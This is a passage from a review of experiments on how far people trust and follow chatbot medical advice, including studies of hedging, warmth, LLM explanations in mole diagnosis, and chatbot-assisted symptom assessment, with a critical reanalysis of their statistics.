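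The two studies still differ in response bias. The GPT-3 readers accepted nearly everything, and no plausible correction to the labels changes that. Denecke and Gabarron's participants were close to neutral, but they were asked directly about accuracy, had a neutral option and could compare answers. All three would make people less ready to accept an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot at home normally has none of these, so the GPT-3 experiment is probably the better guide to how readily people believe an answer in ordinary use.

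### Newer models and smaller faults

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used recent chatbots' answers to real questions, which neither of the previous two studies did. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 questions from the AskDocs forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

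| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay raters: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay raters: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay raters: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

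Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians distinguished between the models while lay people rated them all as comparably good. That holds for lay ratings of trust, where the models differed by only 0.15 points, but not for actionability (whether the advice gives clear steps), where the gap was 0.71 and lay raters ranked the models in the same order as physicians did for accuracy. Lay raters noticed a difference between the models, but it barely affected their trust. They also found ChatGPT-5's answers, which physicians considered the most complete, the hardest to understand.

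The correlation between lay trust and physicians' accuracy ratings across each model's 30 answers indicates whether readers trusted its better answers more than its worse ones, which the model's average doesn't show. The correlation was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. With so few answers, each figure could easily be off by 0.3.

Another problem is that the panels were small. The reliability of the average ratings was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay raters, where 1 would mean no random disagreement in the averages. Random disagreement weakens any correlation between the panels. Even if the lay raters' underlying trust had followed the physicians' underlying judgment perfectly, the expected correlation would have been only about 0.5, the square root of 0.49 × 0.50. The correlation for Gemini is close to that maximum, while the correlation for ChatGPT is close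 to zero. There is no obvious reason why lay people would track accuracy almost perfectly for one model and not at all for another, so much of the difference is probably noise.

A panel of ten can reveal a large difference, such as the one in actionability, but it is too small to establish that lay people in general can't detect differences in accuracy, especially when all ten are students or graduates with an average age of about 25. The panel also had few outright errors to detect, since physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings for each model. The instructions explained trustworthiness as whether an answer sounds "reliable and believable", and a well-written wrong answer can easily sound that way.

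### Trust in chatbots and trust in an answer

People are warier of medical chatbots in general than these ratings suggest. In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Nov and colleagues asked the participants in their source-identification study how much they would trust a chatbot with various tasks. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.94 for logistical matters such as appointments and insurance, 3.52 for preventive care, 2.90 for diagnostic advice and 2.89 for treatment advice. Only 38% rated their trust in treatment advice at 4 or more.

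These questions were about chatbots in general rather than specific treatment advice, and someone who distrusts chatbots can still find nothing wrong with a particular answer. Acceptance was much higher in the experiments that showed readers actual answers, even when Shekar and colleagues told them that an AI had written the answers.

A general distrust of AI also can't protect people who don't realise that an AI wrote what they are reading. In *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification*, only 7.3% of the 344 people who read AI-written material about childhood asthma recognised that an AI had written it, while 80.6% of those who read an expert's text attributed it to an expert. Most readers seem to have assumed that an expert wrote what they read. Overall, medical professionals identified the source about as often (32.5%) as patients'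 families did (31.9%).

### Whether readers go by intuition

Readers who can't check an answer may accept it if it agrees with what they already believe, which would explain much of this evidence. They would catch implausible errors, such as the claim that heartburn is never dangerous, but miss plausible ones, such as lung surgery for a condition called emphysema. They would also reject accurate advice that surprised them.

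Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested the prediction about surprising advice. They asked 1,502 American adults to read conversations in which a fictional patient received advice about lowering cholesterol and about chest discomfort. Half read intuitive advice, to cut down on saturated fat and to seek emergency care. The other half read counterintuitive advice, which allowed full-fat dairy alongside fewer carbohydrates and recommended treating acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely. Both kinds of advice were accurate. They also attributed the same advice to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

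Participants rated the credibility of the intuitive advice at 3.46 out of 5 on average, and the counterintuitive advice at 3.12. The gap was wider for chest discomfort (0.48) than for cholesterol (0.20), and did not depend significantly on the stated source of the advice. The source affected credibility about as much as intuitiveness did, with averages of 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Intuitiveness had a larger effect than the source on ratings of whether the patient should take the advice.

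The source may affect ratings less in practice than in the study by Landrum and colleagues, who excluded anyone who could not say where the advice came from. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) found that telling readers an AI had written a short text about nutrition did not change their ratings, but only 41.5% of the readers who were told had noticed the source. Intuitiveness doesn't depend on a label, so it can affect readers who never notice the source.

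These results support the idea that readers rate accurate advice lower when it surprises them. The evidence is weaker for chest discomfort, where the counterintuitive advice was to stay away from the emergency room. A sensible person might hesitate to endorse that advice for a stranger, however well argued, because being wrong could cause serious harm. The wider gap in that scenario could reflect caution as much as intuition.

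The experiment included no wrong advice, so it did not test whether people believe wrong advice when it is intuitive. Landrum told Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, that the study had not examined whether people can tell when AI medical advice is right or wrong. The half of the explanation about intuitive wrong advice rests mainly on Denecke and Gabarron's five wrong answers, and on examples such as the one about lung surgery. Readers most often rejected the most sweeping of the five answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a qualitative study of 192 participants by Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), adds some support from outside medicine. It identified intuition as a factor in how people notice a language model's false statements. But people's accounts of how they noticed an error can't show how many errors they missed.

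Readers may be relying on knowledge rather than intuition. For example, a reader may reject the claim about heartburn because they know that chest symptoms can be serious. The two explanations make the same prediction whenever a reader's beliefs are correct. They differ where common belief is wrong, because a reader going by intuition will then prefer the wrong answer. To test this, researchers could write four answers to each question, covering every combination of accurate or inaccurate and intuitive or counterintuitive, and have physicians confirm the labels. If intuition explains most of what readers do, d-prime should be high when the accurate answer is intuitive and below zero when the inaccurate answer is intuitive.

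If the explanation is right, studies will keep producing different values of d-prime, because the value depends on how well readers' beliefs match medical knowledge on the chosen topics and how far the errors depart from those beliefs. The higher figure would also be a poor guide to how well readers detect errors in real use. A language model learns to predict text that people might plausibly have written, so the mistakes it makes without being asked to will tend to sound plausible, while those in a deliberately requested inaccurate answer need not.

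## Experiments that change how an answer sounds

Most of the studies so far compared answers that differed in content as well as wording. To learn whether wording alone affects trust, researchers have to give different people the same advice in different styles. A style might make readers more or less willing to accept any answer, or it might lower d-prime by making wrong answers harder to tell from right ones. An experiment needs both accurate and inaccurate answers to distinguish these effects.

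### False advice from a conversational assistant

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style leads people to trust false health advice. The 477 participants, all American adults, were told they were trying out a new AI health assistant called Aida. Aida was really a prepared script, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the experiment. Every participant saw false health claims for about eight seconds each, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

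Some participants used a highly conversational version of Aida, which greeted them, made small talk, referred to details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The others received replies that Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* describes as instant and impersonal.

Liao and Sundar measured the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. Participants who used the conversational version of Aida held this assumption less strongly, and the less strongly participants held it, the more they trusted Aida. The style did not make Aida seem more accurate or objective, according to Век. But *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University press release, reports that participants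 did find the information more credible. People can apparently find a claim more believable without judging its source to be more accurate in general.

Liao and Sundar assigned the styles at random, so the style made Aida seem less mechanical. But they did not control that impression directly, so its link with trust is only a correlation. Someone who likes chatbots may both trust Aida and find it less mechanical. Liao also told McVerry that people trust even the ginger claim more when it comes from a very conversational AI. That compares two versions of Aida and doesn't mean that most participants believed the claim.

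Aida never gave accurate advice in the experiment, so the results measure how much people trusted it, not how well they could tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice. The conversational style might have increased trust in accurate advice just as much, making people readier to believe Aida but no worse at telling right from wrong. The experiment can't distinguish this from the style increasing trust in false claims much more than in true ones.

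Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants could check what Aida told them. Some couldn't check, some had to click a button and check before continuing, and others could choose whether to click it. The rest saw only a cue. McVerry describes it as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век describes it as a "verify" button that didn't work.

The cue made almost no difference to trust. Participants who checked the information found it much less credible and trusted Aida less. But only 61 of the 122 people who could choose whether to check did so.

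The fairest comparison is between people who had to check and people who couldn't, because those who chose to check may have been more suspicious to begin with. But even that comparison covers only false claims, so the experiment can't distinguish a checking tool that lowers trust only in false claims from one that makes people doubt everything.

### Warmth with right and wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) did include accurate answers, though its questions were about general knowledge, not health. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a GPT-4.1 chatbot, which gave each of them three right answers and three wrong ones. They could also search the web. Some participants had a neutral chatbot and others a warm one. The warm answers were the neutral ones rewritten to include emojis and emotional words, "Amazing question!"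 at the start and a friendly offer of more help at the end.

Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's (p = 0.030). Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement, so a person who would have agreed with half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would agree with about two-thirds of the warm chatbot's. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance.

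However, warmth also nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with right answers (p = 0.057). Only the effect for wrong answers is significant, but the two are almost the same size on the log-odds scale (0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones, with standard errors of about 0.34). The most likely interpretation is that warmth made people more willing to accept whatever the chatbot told them, and there is no sign that it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even this greater willingness is uncertain, because the effect was smaller and not significant when Yazan and colleagues analysed all the answers together (p = 0.077).

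When the chatbot was wrong, warmth also had no significant effect on how often participants found the right answer (p = 0.35). Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose a different wrong one, which couldn't happen with a yes-or-no medical question.

The two chatbots differed fairly mildly in warmth. Participants rated the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one 5.66. Ordinary chatbots already seem rather friendly, and a comparison with a colder chatbot might have produced a larger effect.

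According to Yazan and colleagues, Anderl and colleagues (2024) found that people consider information more credible, and are worse at detecting inaccuracies in it, when it is presented in a conversation rather than in static text such as a Wikipedia article. Unlike emojis and compliments, a conversational format may therefore make errors harder to detect.

Another result from Yazan and colleagues supports the idea that readers accept what agrees with their existing beliefs. Participants who felt more familiar with a topic agreed more often with the chatbot's wrong answers about it (p = 0.008) and were less likely to find the right one (p = 0.005). The researchers had picked the most common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a moderately informed person might well have believed it already.

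### Answers that express uncertainty

The best evidence on confidence comes from medical questions. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people would be unable to answer. Most participants also saw answers that the researchers had collected in July 2023 from an AI search engine, Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

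Kim and colleagues compared four groups, all of which could use the internet. The control group saw AI answers that began with a plain "Yes" or "No". For two other groups, the researchers replaced that opening with a hedge in a randomly chosen half of the answers. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group saw no AI answers.

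First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% in the control group to 74.8%, and raised the share of questions participants answered correctly from 63.9% to 72.8%. Both differences were significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant (77.6% agreement and 67.9% correct).

Kim and colleagues infer that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. This inference is tentative, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. When hedged answers were compared with plain ones within each group, impersonal hedges reduced agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person hedges reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%.

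The researchers also analysed right and wrong AI answers separately. On a yes-or-no question, a participant who accepts a wrong answer gets the question wrong, so the researchers' figures convert directly into acceptance rates. The table adds d-prime and c.

| | Accurate accepted | Inaccurate accepted | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
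| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |
| No AI answers (same answer as the AI) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 | −0.20 |

These percentages are estimates from statistical models, and they tend to be more extreme than the raw shares. The control group and the hedged answers also had separate models, so comparisons between groups are rough. The experiment included only four wrong answers, so small differences in d-prime mean little.

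A hedge on a particular answer mostly raised participants' threshold for accepting it. In the first-person group, it reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8 points and of right ones by 3, while d-prime stayed about the same. In the impersonal group, it reduced acceptance of both kinds by 12 to 15 points, and d-prime fell. Kim and colleagues had placed the hedges at random, so they couldn't help participants decide which answers to doubt.

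The first-person group's advantage over the control group is harder to explain, because it extends to answers without a hedge. The first-person group rejected 44% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 33% in the control group. Seeing hedges on some answers may have prompted the first-person group to examine the others more carefully. The groups may also have differed by chance.

Hedges would help more if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. If first-person hedges appeared on every wrong answer and no right one, and participants reacted to each answer as they did in the experiment, they would accept 92% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, for a d-prime of 1.47. If the hedges appeared only on right answers, d-prime would be 1.08. For impersonal hedges, d-prime would be 1.58 with hedges only on wrong answers and 0.51 with hedges only on right ones, so badly placed hedges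 could make it much harder for readers to tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly.

Even with a hedge, the wrong answers convinced about half of the participants. Among people who saw no AI answers, only 35% reached the same wrong conclusions. Hedging therefore reduced the harm from the AI's wrong answers but didn't remove it.

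The ratings of trust captured only part of this effect. First-person hedges lowered participants' confidence in the AI's answers from 3.95 to 3.66 out of 5 and their willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91, but their belief that the system was trustworthy hardly changed (3.90 to 3.86). A study that measured only that belief would have found no effect, even though people acted differently.

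### How much the exact words matter

The effect of a hedge depends heavily on its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared many opening phrases and, according to Kim and colleagues, used trivia questions. People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on "I would answer it's" 68% of the time but on "I'm pretty sure it's" only 52% of the time, so a phrase that claims some confidence can be less persuasive than one that claims none. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but the gap between 4% and 92% is far too large to be noise.

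The medical hedges had a much weaker effect, probably in part because Kim and colleagues changed only the opening of the answer. The rest, with its explanation and links to sources, was as confident as before, which gave readers some reason to discount the opening "I'm not sure". The word "maybe" in the trivia answers may also have added to readers' doubt.

The subject of the uncertainty also matters. The hedge in GPT-3's answer about lung surgery concerns whether the operation would work, not whether it is the right treatment for the condition, which is where the answer went wrong. Readers can miss this distinction even when a hedge is deliberate. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed the difficulty of the question or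 conflicting information.

This may help explain why tone had so little effect in Denecke and Gabarron's study, where an answer could be tentative about the illness without casting doubt on the advice. It is also a reason to distinguish general disclaimers from hedges. In a study by Metzger and colleagues (2024), the assertiveness of a chatbot's style changed people's trust, but disclaimers about its limitations did not (cited in Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026, *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*).

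### Length, polish and empathy

The effect of length is harder to isolate because a longer reply usually contains more information, which is a good reason to prefer it. The warm answers used by Yazan and colleagues had an added greeting and closing offer that made them longer than the neutral ones, so length could explain some of the apparent effect of warmth.

Answers don't have to be long for readers to overtrust them, since readers accepted most of GPT-3's inaccurate answers, which were short. A fair test of length would add sentences with no new evidence or advice to both right and wrong answers, then compare how much acceptance of each rises.

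The HealthTap physicians' untidy replies also differed from GPT-3's in content, so to test polish in a similar way, researchers would have to put the same typing errors into half of the copies of each answer. None of the experiments on warmth, conversation or hedging does this, so they don't show how much of people's trust comes from good writing. Conversational style also differs from fluency, because a blunt, impersonal answer can be fluent.

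Most of the evidence on empathy comes from ratings. Raters found ChatGPT's replies to the AskDocs questions more empathetic than the physicians' replies, and Ruben and colleagues' participants also rated them higher for trust. But the replies also differed in length, wording and medical content, so these ratings can't show that empathy caused the higher trust, let alone that it makes errors harder to notice.

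These ratings of warmth and preference therefore do not show that empathetic wording makes people believe bad medical advice, although the results on warmth make it plausible. Researchers could test this by adding the same sympathetic sentences to accurate and inaccurate answers while leaving the advice unchanged. The warmth experiment is only a partial substitute, because an emoji in an answer about forests is very different from sympathy for someone who is ill.

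### Whether style makes people check

A chatbot's style could also protect people by prompting them to look at the sources. Degachi and colleagues asked 57 online participants to do a health search with one of two chatbot personas, which differed in warmth and formality. They conclude that changing the persona is a promising way to influence how often people use source pages. They found that the persona's effect on source checking depended on participants' health literacy.

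The sample was very small for these questions. With about 28 people per persona, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and testing whether the effect varies with health literacy requires many more people. The personas also differed in both warmth and formality, so the results don't show which of the two mattered. Earlier findings cited by Degachi and colleagues suggest that the right style may depend on the topic. For example, people rated mental-wellbeing chatbots higher when they used emojis, but rated physical-wellbeing chatbots lower when they did.

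Hedges seem to prompt some checking. In Kim and colleagues' first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for an estimated 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Both rates are far below the 93% among people who had no AI answer. Self-reports of checking are also unreliable. Across the groups that saw AI answers, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles.

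Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which web pages participants visited, instead of asking them. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open such pages (p < 0.001), and people opened them more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot (p = 0.007). Neither the chatbot's warmth (p = 0.50) nor whether its answer was right or wrong (p = 0.92) had a significant effect on whether participants opened these pages.

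## Experiments in which people decide with AI help

In some experiments, such as the one on hedging by Kim and colleagues, participants get advice from an AI and then make their own judgment, which researchers score as right or wrong. These experiments show what people do with a wrong answer. Ratings don't show this, since someone might distrust an answer and still follow it for lack of an alternative. A participant who misses an error and relies on it will usually decide wrongly. People also make mistakes unaided, so researchers need to measure how well participants decide without the AI.

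Such experiments can reveal automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed the bias to how people allocate their attention. That explanation fits pilots and doctors, who can often catch a machine's mistake if they look closely. But a lay reader may have nothing to check a wrong medical answer against, even when paying full attention.

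### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) asked 623 people without medical backgrounds to decide whether photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Participants first learned the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each participant then made two decisions about each of 12 photographs, drawn from a pool that was half melanomas.

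The AI was an image classifier that the researchers had trained. It actually made the errors that participants saw, but the researchers selected the photographs so that, for every participant, it classified ten correctly and two incorrectly, which is close to its normal accuracy.

Each participant received one of four kinds of help. Some saw only the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the diagnosis, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short written explanation from GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis and instructed it to explain why the classifier had reached it, so GPT-4V justified wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

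Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The figures of 13% and 21% that news reports give for LLM explanations must be percentage points rather than proportional changes. Ten gains of 13.4 points and two losses of 21.1 points average to a gain of 7.65 points over 12 photographs, which matches the last column.

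The baseline is the same people's decisions before they saw the AI's diagnosis. In half of the experimental conditions, people saw the diagnosis from the start, so the figures presumably come from the other half. No group looked at the photographs twice without help, but a second look alone would be unlikely to improve decisions on the photographs the AI got right and worsen them on the others.

### What the explanations changed

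There were only two possible diagnoses, so the results can be converted into acceptance rates, d-prime and the criterion c. The next table is based on the assumption that initial accuracy was 69.7% in every group and on both kinds of photograph.

| | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI help (same answer as the AI) | 70% | 30% | 1.03 | 0.00 |
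| Diagnosis only | 78% | 45% | 0.91 | −0.33 |
| LLM explanation | 83% | 51% | 0.92 | −0.50 |

The LLM explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's diagnosis, but did not change how well they told its right diagnoses from its wrong ones. D-prime is also 0.92 or 0.93 with heat maps and with similar photographs. The assumption about initial accuracy is probably wrong, since the AI's errors may have occurred on photographs that people also found hard. If people were initially right about only half of those photographs, d-prime falls but remains almost equal in the two conditions, at 0.55 with the diagnosis alone and 0.57 with an LLM explanation.

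The explanations did not help people catch errors, even though people could compare them with the photograph, and one example in the paper suggests why. The classifier misclassified a dysplastic nevus, an unusual-looking but benign mole, as a melanoma, and the explanation from GPT-4V was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely described features that weren't there, but often relied on ambiguous ones. A participant who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign could see some asymmetry in the photograph and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. To catch the error, they would have needed to know that benign moles can also be asymmetric.

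Participants also seemed insensitive to how good an explanation was. Three dermatologists graded the explanations, though they agreed only moderately about which were poor. When the AI was right, the LLM's advantage over heat maps and similar photographs was more noticeable among explanations with low grades. GPT-4V wrote each explanation in a single attempt, and nobody made the poor ones bad on purpose, although DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes them as "intentionally low quality".

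### Whether people follow wrong advice more readily than right advice

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the model hurts performance more when it is wrong than it helps when it is right. The figures support this, but people who are already right 70% of the time can gain at most 30 points from good advice and can lose up to 70 from bad advice. With LLM explanations, they gained about 44% of the possible gain and lost about 30% of the possible loss, so the figures don't show that people found wrong advice more convincing.

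This calculation also assumes that participants were initially as accurate on the photographs the AI got wrong as on those it got right. If they followed right and wrong advice equally readily, their initial accuracy on the photographs the AI got wrong must have been about 38%, which is worse than guessing. That is possible for two misleading photographs out of 12. If it was not the case, participants resisted the wrong diagnoses somewhat more than the right ones.

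Participants averaged 76% with the AI's help, but they would have got 83% (ten of 12 photographs) right by copying its answer every time. If all errors are equally serious, ignoring a fairly accurate AI can therefore be as much of a mistake as trusting it too much.

Xu and colleagues also found that the most deferential participants were less accurate before seeing the AI's diagnosis, at 65.8% against 72.5% for the rest. They infer that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they classed participants as deferential if they misjudged both of the photographs that the AI misdiagnosed. That would include anyone who misjudged both before seeing the AI's diagnosis and never changed their mind. Those two mistakes would also lower their initial accuracy, and a single extra mistake lowers it by 8 points, more than the 6.7-point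 difference between the groups.

### Whether physicians resist wrong advice

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph without a list to choose from. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and about 21.5 percentage points more often with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors, and news reports repeat this.

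However, people who are right 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would appear unaffected. To find out whether physicians resist bad advice, researchers would need to know how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, or test them on cases they usually get right.

The best evidence that experience helps comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. The share of participants who deferred fully to the AI was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). Part of this gap may again be due to skill, since less skilled people are more likely to err on cases that are hard for the AI, with or without its advice.

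Other research also suggests that AI help has mixed results for physicians. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians relied on the models when they shouldn't have. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations (p = 0.013). The benefit was small, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

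The effect on confidence differed more clearly between physicians and lay people. With LLM explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). Among lay people, confidence matched accuracy less well with LLM explanations when the AI was wrong. People who are confident in a wrong answer have less reason to seek more information or see a doctor.

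### Seeing the AI's answer first

A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom may see its answer before forming their own view. To test whether this matters, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to decide first and then see the AI's diagnosis, or to see the diagnosis first and then reconsider with it hidden.

Participants who saw the AI first were more often fully deferential to it. Among lay people, the fully deferential share was 8.4 points higher on average, but the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the participants (p between 0.067 and 0.170, depending on the kind of help). The order made no significant difference to final accuracy (p = 0.65). Among physicians with LLM explanations, the fully deferential share was 19 points higher, but the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each,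 so the difference amounts to roughly four people.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* claims that whether people saw the AI's diagnosis first mattered almost as much as who was judging, which overstates these results. In the abstract of the journal version, reproduced in Stanford's *All Publications*, the researchers claim only that seeing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Writing down a guess before asking the AI takes almost no effort, so it may be worth doing even on weak evidence.

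### When the help outweighs the harm

The gains and losses from LLM explanations show how accurate an AI must be before lay people are better off with it. If the AI is right with probability p, the average change in accuracy is 13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) points. This is zero when

p = 21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1) = 0.61

so the AI has to be right more than about 61% of the time. The break-even point is between 61% and 63% for all four kinds of help. LLM explanations raise the stakes, with larger gains and larger losses, but barely move the point at which the gains win.

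This treats every decision as equally important. If a decision spoiled by wrong advice does k times as much harm as a decision corrected by right advice does good, the break-even point becomes 21.1k / (13.4 + 21.1k).

| Harm of a spoiled decision relative to the benefit of a corrected one (k) | Accuracy the AI needs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 94% |

The classifier in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so its help was worth having when k was below about 3.2.

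For moles, k could well be higher than that. Averaged over the four kinds of help, the AI improved participants' accuracy on ordinary moles by 11.1 points, but on melanomas by only 0.5 points (p = 0.55, 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.3). It mostly prevented false alarms, which typically lead to a visit to the doctor, while a missed melanoma can be fatal. If the true effect on melanomas was a loss of 1.2 points, and missing a melanoma is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm, the AI did more harm than good on these photographs. However, half of the photographs showed melanomas. The share is presumably much lower among the moles that people photograph at home, which makes preventing false alarms more valuable overall.

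The break-even point also depends on what people would do without the AI. If they could do a reasonable web search instead, the AI has to be more accurate to be worth using. Participants in the mole experiment had only the photograph and a short lesson, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without AI answers could search the internet, and usually did. People who saw plain AI answers agreed with right answers 10.6 percentage points more often than that group, and with wrong answers 31.7 points more often, which puts the break-even point at 75% accuracy. This figure is rough, since it rests on only four wrong answers, but it is a useful check because it comes from written answers rather than diagnoses of photographs.

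Both estimates assume that people would respond to the AI in the same way if it were more accurate or less accurate. They also assume that the AI gives everyone one clear answer, which isn't what happens when people describe their symptoms to a chatbot.

### Conversations with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied such conversations in an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition they considered relevant to their choice.

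Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as naming a relevant condition if it included at least one from the doctors' combined list.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the LLMs to test them without a person in between.

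| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a participant: LLM mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer: named a relevant condition | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| LLM alone: right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant's final answer: right course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

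The control group was significantly better at naming a relevant condition than any group with an LLM (p < 0.001). Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the LLM users, which implies that the control group's rate was no more than about 48%. Bean and colleagues understate this result in their abstract, where they describe the LLM users as "no better than the control group". The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

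In a plain-language summary of the study, the researchers conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The results support this for naming conditions but show no clear advantage either way for deciding what to do, which matters more to a patient's safety.

### Where the right answer was lost

The first three rows of the table show two separate failures. The LLMs named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversations with participants. Most of this drop presumably occurred because participants left out symptoms or the LLMs misunderstood them. The second drop was larger. Only about half of the participants who were shown a relevant condition included it in their final answer, even assuming that everyone who named one got it from the chatbot.

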